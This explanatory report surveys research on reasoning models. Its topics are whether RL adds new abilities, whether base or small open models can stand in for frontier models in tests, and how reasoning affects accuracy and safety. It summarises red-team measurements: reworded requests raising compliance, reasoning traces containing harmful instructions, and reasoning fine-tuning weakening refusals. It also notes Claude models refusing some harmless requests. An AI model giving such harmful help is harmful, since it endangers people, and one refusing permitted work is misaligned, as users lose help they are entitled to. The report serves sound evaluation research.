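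In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du avoided the need for a second model by changing only how they sampled answers. They raised the probability of each complete response to a power α = 4 and then rescaled, so that probable responses became much more probable. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens probabilities one token at a time. In an invented example with α = 2, one response begins with token A and has a 40% chance, while three responses begin with token B and have a 20% chance each. Lowering the temperature gives A and B weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so the response begins with B 69% of the time. Sharpening whole responses gives them weights of 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so the response beginning with A, which is the most likely single response, is chosen 57% of the time.

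No computer can list every possible response, so the algorithm uses an approximation. It writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns to it, and repeats. The algorithm never checks whether an answer is correct.

Karan and Du report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

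| | MATH-500 (competition maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL version, ordinary method | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low-temperature sampling deserves as much attention as the new method, power sampling. On MATH-500, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the base model and the RL version with no extra training and almost no extra tokens, whereas power sampling used about 8.8 times as many tokens as normal. Power sampling beat the RL version on programming, but that version's RL had used only maths problems. One of the three "base models" in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is an instruct model.

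### Replies from longer and more selective training

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the falling pass@k curves that is compatible with RL teaching new abilities. RL usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise pass@256 further. It also narrows the range of answers the model gives, so the model no longer solves some problems that it used to solve only rarely. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised single-try accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7%, averaged over two benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

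Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training. More problems went from solvable to unsolved, so the total solved fell. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With the scoring method used for Olmo 3, the model would learn nothing from eight failures, because every score would equal the group's mean. Chen and colleagues penalise wrong answers directly, which moves probability towards answers the model has not tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, as another way past the base model's limits.

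The measured gains are small so far. The full method in Chen and colleagues' paper raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On the paper's other three benchmarks, the method gained at most 0.4 points.

Longer training may matter more. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prolonged RL in a project called ProRL. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model kept gaining the ability to solve more problems on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but levelled off on others. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar but smaller effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model. Brief RL mostly taught it to format answers as the grader required. After 2,000 further steps, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they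 ignored formatting.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but this isn't strong evidence of hidden ability because it solved these problems in 23.5% of single tries. It failed them in the original test because that test always took the most probable next token. Problems this easy can't show whether RL adds abilities the base model lacks.

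*MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many open models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 tries, so these benchmarks leave RL almost nothing new to solve. It offers 181 problems that at least one tested model failed to solve in 1,024 tries, including 41 that every model failed. Some of the tested models were distilled reasoning models, but none had more than 8 billion parameters, so the problems may not be hard for larger models.

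Much of the dispute is about what it means for a model to be unable to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so with enough tries it would eventually produce any solution. The claim that a base model already had an ability is therefore testable only with a stated number of tries. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of tries and would probably fail 256 times in a row. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 35% of tries. Yue and colleagues could call this a more efficient use of existing ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the same kind of change, in which RL strengthens solvable sub-tasks until the model can combine them, as a new skill. Both descriptions are accurate, but the success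 rates are more useful than either description for choosing a model to test.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews the debate, concludes that RL's effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. RL makes success more reliable on problems the model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. This conclusion fits the experiments above better than either extreme.

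The RL comparisons by Yue, Venhoff, Karan, Chen, Du and their colleagues do not settle whether tests of base models can stand in for tests of GPT-6.2 Astra or its rivals, because they used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly maths problems. Chen and colleagues' RL runs lasted 140 steps on about 7,500 problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would surpass its base model after much larger RL runs, or after training in which it acts over many turns. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI's flagship models, because OpenAI does not release the base models behind them.

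Olmo 3 Think learned from the traces of two stronger reasoning models before any RL, so it is more like the distilled models and QwQ-32B than the models trained only with RL. For reasoning models built this way, Yue's and Venhoff's own results suggest that later training adds something the base model lacked, rather than only eliciting what it already had.

### One answer, after later training

Chatbot users normally read one answer per question. If the model solves a problem in 2% of tries, 49 of every 50 users will get a wrong answer, even if its pass@64 is high. Generating 64 answers helps only if something can pick out a correct one. A programmer can run tests on 64 pieces of code, but a patient with 64 suggested diagnoses has no such check. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time.

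Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning adds no new ability, it can still raise a model's single-try success rate from 2% to 60% on the problems people bring to it. The base model's single-try score does not show that gain.

Other behaviour depends less on hidden ability than on training after pretraining. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers are justified in treating a model's answer as an attempt to succeed only once it has been fine-tuned on good responses. A base model has not had this training, so when asked for something dangerous, it might comply, refuse, or write a second question in the same style. Its refusal rate reflects how similar text tends to continue, because the developer has not yet trained it to follow a policy on what to refuse. Preference training also shapes tone by rewarding some ways of answering over others. Tool use requires writing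 requests in the exact form that the surrounding software accepts, which developers mostly teach after pretraining.

Latent ability matters more to people who can retrain a model or sample from it thousands of times. If an attacker with open weights needs only one usable answer in 64 and can recognise it, they may care little about how the model usually answers.

### Questions that suit a base-model test

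Base models are the right models to test for questions about pretraining itself. A developer who wants to compare two sets of pretraining data can train a model on each and test both before later training changes them. Chan and colleagues accept this use because base-model scores often correlate with scores after later training. They add that a higher score after later training may reflect better instruction-following more than better reasoning.

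Testing a base model can also show what later training might bring out. One sound solution is enough to show this if someone has checked the reasoning, but even a long run of failures rules out little. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1% (the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.2%), and RL can build on a rate like that. Distillation might succeed even if the true rate is zero.

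A base model's score depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Karan and Du measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling. Chen and colleagues measured the same model at 64.5%, about 15 points higher, by using a lower temperature and accepting a correct answer in any marked box. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of solved examples in the prompt could change scores substantially. For hard problems, it omits the examples, which can limit how long the model reasons, and uses pass@k with many samples.

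A base-model test can't establish how often a reasoning model makes errors, shows a bias or refuses a request. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers who study reasoning start by testing instruct models, but they use "instruct" for any model trained to follow instructions, including reasoning models. A researcher who follows this advice with a cheap model that answers directly avoids the instruction-following confound, but still has to estimate how much that model's results differ from those of a reasoning model.

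## How reasoning changes responses to harmful requests

After pretraining, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a study of refusals needs at least an instruct model. A reasoning model may still refuse more or less often than an instruct model from the same family. Researchers usually compare the two by their *unsafe rate*, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, normally another language model, marks as giving real help.

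Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and several other families. They used harmful requests from two public collections, taking 1,200 from AILuminate and 440 from SORRY-Bench, which has ten requests in each of 44 categories. A loading error dropped four of the SORRY-Bench requests from the Olmo and Qwen3 runs. Each model answered each request once. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, judged the final answer and, in the Qwen3 runs, the reasoning trace.

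### Unsafe rates in the Olmo 3 family

These are the percentages of final answers that the judge marked unsafe:

| Olmo 3 model (7 billion parameters) | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
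| Think, after preference training | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The pretrained base model is a very poor stand-in for the final Think model. Its unsafe rate is about five times Think's on SORRY-Bench and more than twice Think's on AILuminate. The final Instruct model's rate is much closer in percentage points, but it is too low, which is the more serious error for safety. It is about half of Think's rate on SORRY-Bench and about a third lower on AILuminate. A researcher who tested only Instruct could report that fewer than 5% of answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe, which would be false for Think.

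The difference between the branches was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning (RL). Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, and further fine-tuning on ordinary instruct data lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.9% to 3.0%. So a model can have some reasoning training and still have a low unsafe rate, at least when the developer trains it on other data afterward.

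The team made the RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the same base model, and how safe they were depended heavily on the training problems. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on general chat gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the one trained on maths, 25.7% for code, 20.2% for a mixture and 10.3% for following precise instructions. These results include examples of RL making a model less safe and of RL making one safer.

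Maths training barely changed the base model's unsafe rate, lowering it by about 4 points on SORRY-Bench and raising it by about 4 on AILuminate. A pretrained base model rarely refuses to begin with, so this result doesn't show what the same training would do to a model that has already learned to refuse.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

The Olmo branches differ in their data, so Latif and colleagues also tested hybrid Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on, which kept the weights the same within each pair. In the last column, a response counts as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the answer gives real help.

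| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Increase when the trace also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | 10.0 points |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 13.4 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 6.5 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 5.2 points |

The abstract states that more reasoning "increases the unsafe rate in all cases". The measured rate did rise in all four pairs, but the result for answers at 8 billion parameters is weak. A paired test gave p = 0.0535, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Two runs of one Olmo checkpoint with the same settings differed by 0.9 points in unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench, so an increase of 1.7 points is not far above ordinary variation. The body of the paper qualifies the abstract's claim, stating that the audit does not establish a universal causal effect of reasoning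 training.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that switching reasoning on increased harmful answers most in the largest of three Qwen3 models, although the four pairs above might suggest that the effect disappears in larger models. On 2,000 harmful requests from another collection, WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion.

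Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found a less regular pattern. In their tests, reasoning made mid-sized models safer but increased the risk from larger ones, which they attribute to a tendency to help whatever the request. They also scored each model's overall safety out of 100, using ten measures of its reasoning trace and answer. Qwen3's score rose from 37.1 at 0.6 billion parameters to 71.0 at 14 billion, but the 235-billion-parameter model scored only 54.0. Caution in the trace raises this score but does not affect a plain unsafe rate. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree about mid-sized models. Extrapolating from the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters would have wrongly predicted a further rise in safety for the largest model.

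Turning reasoning off also doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on the AIME 2024 maths competition, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the "off" mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. If the same happens with harmful requests, comparing the two modes understates the difference between reasoning and answering directly. Both modes also use the same weights, so the comparison leaves out the effect of reasoning training on those weights.

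### Judging traces as well as answers

A model can write out harmful instructions in its trace and then refuse in its answer. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in unsafe answers alone was marginal, but the increase in responses with an unsafe trace or answer was 5.2 points and very unlikely to be chance. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) likewise found that whole responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the model's final answers alone.

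Which measure to use depends on who can read the trace. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read the whole trace, so harmful text there is as available as harmful text in the answer. Most commercial products hide the raw trace, so the answer is the relevant part for their users. An evaluator who tests an open model as a stand-in for a commercial one should report harm in the trace and in the answer separately, as Latif and colleagues do, because the combined figure includes harm that the commercial product may never show.

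Some responses contain a trace but no answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, finished only 63.8% of its responses to AILuminate because it kept repeating itself. The judge marked 18.3% of its finished answers unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would cut this to 11.7%, even though a missing answer is not a refusal. The model repeated itself mostly because it was set to always choose the most probable next token. It finished about 97% of its responses with ordinary random sampling on a separate set of 200 prompts from the same two collections.

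The choice of judge can change which of two models appears safer. Latif and colleagues had three models judge a shared set of responses. Haiku marked about 23% of them unsafe, a GPT model 16%, and Claude Opus 11%. In more than half of the disagreements they examined, only Haiku marked the response unsafe, often for a borderline explanation or a long discussion of a harmful subject. The judges mostly ranked the models alike, but Haiku rated the RL-Zero model trained on general chat less safe than the pretrained base model, with unsafe rates of 67% and 50%. The other two judges rated the RL-Zero model slightly safer than the base model, at 31% against 33% for the GPT judge and 21% against 28% for Opus.

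### How reasoning training can weaken refusals

Huang and colleagues found a much larger effect than the Qwen3 switch produces. They compared Qwen-32B-instruct with s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on problems with worked reasoning traces. Both models answered 1,000 harmful questions, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% before this training to 60.4% after it. For two other reasoning models built from the same instruct model, the share was 50.7% and 29.5%.

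The classifier's definition of harm is broad. In the researchers' example, the harmful question asks for a swear word in Spanish, and the reasoning model uses several hundred words to work out which one the user means. So a rate of 60.4% on such questions doesn't mean the model would help with 60.4% of requests about weapons. The comparison before and after training is still informative, because the questions and the classifier stayed the same.

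This training can weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's safety training can act mainly on the first few words of a response, and that harmless fine-tuning can undo it. An instruct model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse. A trace tends to begin with something like "Okay, so someone asked" and then work towards an answer. Fine-tuning on a thousand such traces makes this kind of opening more likely for every request, including harmful ones.

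The training problems also differ from harmful requests in that the right response is always to solve them. A refusal never appears as a good answer to a maths problem, and it would score zero under RL with checkable answers. A model could learn from this to finish whatever task it is given. Latif and colleagues consider a conflict between completing tasks and refusing them plausible, but say they have not identified it as the cause in their models.

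One result fits the explanation about opening words. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were much less safe when they wrote a reasoning trace, but not when the researchers disabled it. If fine-tuning had erased the models' ability to refuse, disabling the trace would not have restored that ability.

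Further training can restore refusals, but it sometimes makes the model much worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for about ten minutes on eight GPUs, using 1,000 harmful questions paired with short, direct refusals. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original instruct model's 40.8%. A second dataset, with long reasoning before each answer, preserved more accuracy (56.3%) but left 30.8% of answers harmful. Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the "safety tax" and suggest that it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

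Latif and colleagues' repair of VibeThinker-3B suggests that a reasoning model can be made safer with little loss of accuracy. They made slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy's responses, and moved the weights towards the best-scoring copies while pulling them back towards the starting weights. They used only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless. The share of unsafe responses, now counting trace and answer together, fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% for the instruct model that VibeThinker's developers started from. Accuracy on 200 maths problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. These results come from a single training run, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses in both training and testing. Latif and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests.

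For someone choosing a stand-in, the size of the tax matters less than how much a short final stage of training can change the result. Huang and colleagues started with a reasoning model that had a harmful-answer rate of 60.4%. Training on one dataset cut the rate to 0.8%, while training on another cut it to 30.8%. An outsider who knows only that a company has added reasoning to its model can't tell which of these rates the finished product is closest to.

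### Training a model to reason about safety

In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *deliberative alignment*, a method that trains a model to reason explicitly about written safety rules. A model trained only on maths learns to use its reasoning trace to solve the problem, while a model trained with deliberative alignment also uses it to consider whether the request breaks a rule. Latif and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reasoning can improve safety, and distinguish the ability to reason from reasoning directed at behaving safely. Jia and colleagues credit the method with safer final answers.

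More reasoning can make responses safer after safety training. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, further RL that rewarded safe responses and let the researchers set the length of the trace. They then tested the models on 60 prompts designed to get around refusals. The models gave safe responses more often as the traces grew from 512 to 3,600 tokens. They are similar in size to the Qwen3 models, which became less safe with reasoning switched on. The study compared longer traces with shorter ones, so it does not show how the same models would behave with no trace.

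Balaji and colleagues also found that compressing the weights to 4 bits could reduce the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%. Latif and colleagues used 4-bit weights for the two larger Qwen3 models. Both members of each pair had the same compression, so compression alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the full-precision models might have lower unsafe rates and a different gap.

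### Results for frontier models

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model from 2025, responded harmlessly to 98.45% of requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy in standard mode, and to 99.06% with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length. Reasoning therefore lowered the unsafe rate from 1.55% to 0.94%, whereas it raised the rate in Latif and colleagues' Qwen3 tests. The difference is 0.61 points, with margins of error of 0.46 points for standard mode and 0.36 for extended thinking, so the true effect could be close to zero. Anthropic ran these tests in English only.

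The next Opus model gave even fewer unsafe responses. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong, reports a harmless response rate of 99.78%. It also reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and refused more of them with extended thinking. Reasoning may thus have made these Claude models more cautious in general, not only better at recognising harmful requests. The rate of unsafe responses can't distinguish between these effects, because a model that refused every request would score zero.

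Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. An outside researcher who tests only the bare API could therefore overstate how often claude.ai users get unsafe responses. Anthropic also notes that Opus 5 gives longer and more detailed responses than is desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A judge that only marks responses safe or unsafe could miss this.

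The developer ran these tests with its own prompts and scoring. In an outside check, Latif and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests across the two collections. They tested each commercial model in only one setting, so their results don't show the effect of reasoning.

The unsafe rates for GPT-5.5 are slightly too low. The researchers capped its output at 1,024 tokens, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI suggests reserving for reasoning models. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 115 of the AILuminate requests, perhaps because its hidden reasoning used up the limit, and OpenAI blocked another 96. The researchers counted all 211 as safe. Excluding them raises the unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%.

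### Whether small open models can speak for frontier models

In these results, a small open model's unsafe rate is a poor guide to a frontier model's. Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers more than half the time on both collections. Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate with reasoning on was 20.0%, still well above the commercial models' rates. Researchers also cannot safely assume that reasoning shifts the rate in the same direction for both kinds of model, because it raised the unsafe rate in Latif and colleagues' Qwen3 models and may have lowered it in Claude Opus 4.1.

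The most likely reason is the training that comes after or alongside the reasoning training, since Huang, Latif, Balaji and their colleagues all changed the rate of unsafe responses by changing that training. Size may matter too, but the open models differ from the frontier ones in both size and training, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. A better stand-in for a frontier reasoning model would be a cheaper model from the same company with the same kind of safety training, tested at a similar reasoning setting.

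In the open models, changing the reasoning setting can shift the rate of unsafe responses by several points even though the weights stay fixed, so a refusal test with reasoning off is not enough to clear a model for use with reasoning on. The Qwen3-8B results are also direct evidence for anyone who plans to use that model.

The models' ranking by compliance depends on the test. When SORRY-Bench's own judge scored responses to the original requests, the small instruct model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1%, fewer than any of the three commercial models (17.0% to 23.2%). Latif and colleagues then reworded the requests in 20 ways and recorded each model's highest compliance under any single rewording. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 91.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 23.2% to 58.5% and GPT-5.5 from 17.0% to 26.1%. Using Qwen2.5-1.5B as a stand-in for Opus 4.8 would therefore have underestimated Opus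 4.8's compliance with the original requests and overestimated its compliance with the reworded ones.

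## How reasoning changes accuracy, known failures and behaviour under test

Many claims about what language models cannot do come from tests of models released in 2024 or early 2025. People who cite these results in discussions of current models are using the older models as stand-ins. Other researchers have since repeated some of the tests or disputed the original teams' interpretations of the results. Tests that compare the same model with reasoning on and off show that reasoning reduces some errors and adds others.

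### Irrelevant details in maths problems

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used school-level word problems to study whether language models reason or only match patterns. In one version, the researchers added a sentence with a number that should not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers took this as evidence of pattern matching.

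In March 2026, other researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. Apple had not released its altered questions, so they had Opus 4.6 write an extra sentence for each of 1,000 problems, which gave 945 usable questions. Accuracy fell about as far as in the original study. They then had GPT-5.5 check which of the extra sentences were truly irrelevant, and only 117 were. On those questions, the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

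In the rejected questions, a reasonable solver might use the extra number. One is about a basketball player's points, and the added sentence says that a review found three of his baskets were worth two points, not three. The answer key doesn't account for the correction, so a model that sensibly subtracts three points gets the question wrong. An added sentence that passed the check mentions unpaid days someone took off in February, in a problem about a later month.

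GPT-4o, the older model, also showed no clear drop on the 117 questions, so the newer models had not improved on it in this respect. The gap D was close to zero, and the original measurement, S, was probably wrong.

With only 117 questions, the re-run can't rule out a drop of a few points. Apple's own sentences may also have been less ambiguous, which outsiders can't check. A language model did the filtering, and it may have removed the sentences that confuse language models. A second filter, by Opus, makes that less likely, because it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12% and there was again no significant drop.

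### Small changes to a simple problem

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) used an even simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing N and M leaves the problem just as easy, but GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never.

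The researchers also asked control questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has. Models that failed the main problem did well on these, so they could handle family relations and the arithmetic.

For reasoning models, the team used newer versions of the problem because the original had been public since May 2024. Most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60% accuracy across three versions, while the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%. Using conventional models as a substitute would therefore have greatly underestimated the reasoning models' accuracy. But the reasoning models' accuracy still varied widely when only the numbers in the problem changed.

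One of the newer versions replaces the siblings with friends. These are the percentages of correct answers on that version and on MATH-500, the set of competition problems:

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

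The first and last models in the table are both Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, trained on reasoning traces. Their MATH-500 scores are about 5 points apart, but one solves the friends problem 70% of the time and the other almost never does. Two reasoning models of the same size can be poor stand-ins for each other.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored above 70% across the newer versions and varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that it had been trained on similar problems. They describe o3-mini inconsistently, listing it in one place among the models with strong fluctuations and in another among those with weak ones.

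To show why training data matters, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still did badly on a closely related problem about Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern. A newer model that passes a famous old test may have learned only that test, so a fair re-run needs new questions.

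The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier. It shows that the first reasoning models reduced this failure but did not eliminate it, and it gives no direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

### Puzzles of increasing length

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking and non-thinking models on four puzzles that could be made longer. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

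The effect of reasoning depended on the size of the puzzle. The non-thinking models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the thinking models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. An evaluator who used only small or large puzzles would have seen almost no benefit from reasoning and could have wrongly concluded that the non-thinking model was a good stand-in.

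Shojaee and colleagues interpret the collapse in accuracy on large puzzles as a sign of basic limits in reasoning models. Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that the models ran out of output tokens. They estimated that each move takes about 8 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) places the near-total collapse at around 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,000 tokens. The paper also reports that no answer was cut off in its own test with up to 8 disks. The output limit therefore cannot explain the collapse at that size.

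Their point about accumulated errors is stronger. The 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so a model that gets each move right 98% of the time solves it in about 0.6% of attempts (0.98²⁵⁵), while a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves it in about 77%. Accuracy can therefore collapse as a puzzle gets longer even if the model is no worse at any single move, and two models that score nearly the same on short tasks can score very differently on long ones. The failure still matters to anyone who needs all 255 moves to be right.

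Some of the puzzles also had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, points out that the scoring still counted these as failures by the model.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes answered that the puzzle was impossible. When it could write and run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs. GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, solved the five-pair version with code but gave an invalid solution for 20 pairs. This was a case study with few runs, and the two models differ in more than reasoning.

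A Spanish team repeated and extended Apple's study. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team confirmed that reasoning models do much worse as complexity rises, but blamed many of the failures on the task design and prompts. The decline on long puzzles is therefore better supported than the claim that it reveals a basic limit. These replies also tested 2025 models, so they don't show where a 2026 model would fail.

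### Gains and losses on other tasks

More reasoning can greatly improve accuracy on problems of moderate difficulty. *FlagEval Findings Report* includes results on Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. GPT-5 solved 8.1% of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning effort and 94.4% at its highest. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34.7% with reasoning off and 53.2% with it on.

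On other tasks in the same evaluation, scores rose with reasoning for some models and fell for others. On prompts with exact instructions, such as a minimum word count, GPT-5 improved from 70.2% at its lowest reasoning effort to 88.6% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 75.0% to 70.6% with reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 39.7% to 33.1% on programming problems with reasoning on, partly because some of its programs expected the wrong input format. The test sets were small (57 instruction prompts and 36 programming problems), so the smaller differences could be noise.

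Reasoning sometimes makes almost no difference to accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used three open models to predict how individual people would answer survey questions. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most 2 points, although each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long. The non-reasoning setting is therefore a good stand-in for measuring accuracy on that task, but a worse one for measuring the correlation between predicted and real answers, which rose with reasoning in two of the three models.

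### Factual errors

A reasoning trace can help a model recall a fact, but it can also lead the model away from a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by giving Qwen3 models each question from a TriviaQA set with reasoning off and on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and spoiled a right one on 7.5%. Accuracy rose by only 4.2 points, although nearly one answer in five changed between right and wrong.

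Some answers might also change between two runs in the same mode, if the model samples them at random. Even so, a stand-in can have almost the same error rate as the reasoning model and still get different questions wrong. Someone who wants to know which drug facts a reasoning model gets wrong can't rely on a list of the same model's errors with reasoning off.

Wang and colleagues examined reasoning traces that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and often found expressions of doubt such as "Hmm, not sure". They argue that further steps in maths can derive the answer from the information given, but when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking adds no evidence and may introduce false associations.

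*HalluWorld* (2026) found that reasoning can reduce or increase errors, depending on the kind of question. In two Claude models, reasoning reduced perceptual errors, where a model misreports what the context says, but increased causal errors, where it wrongly works out what would happen next. The researchers suggest that careful reading is enough to answer the perceptual questions, while a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate step.

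The table gives error rates from these studies and from the FlagEval team's questions about obscure facts.

| Type of error | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 34.9% |
| Wrong answers on obscure facts (*FlagEval Findings Report*) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.1% | 28.8% |
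| Perceptual errors (*HalluWorld*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
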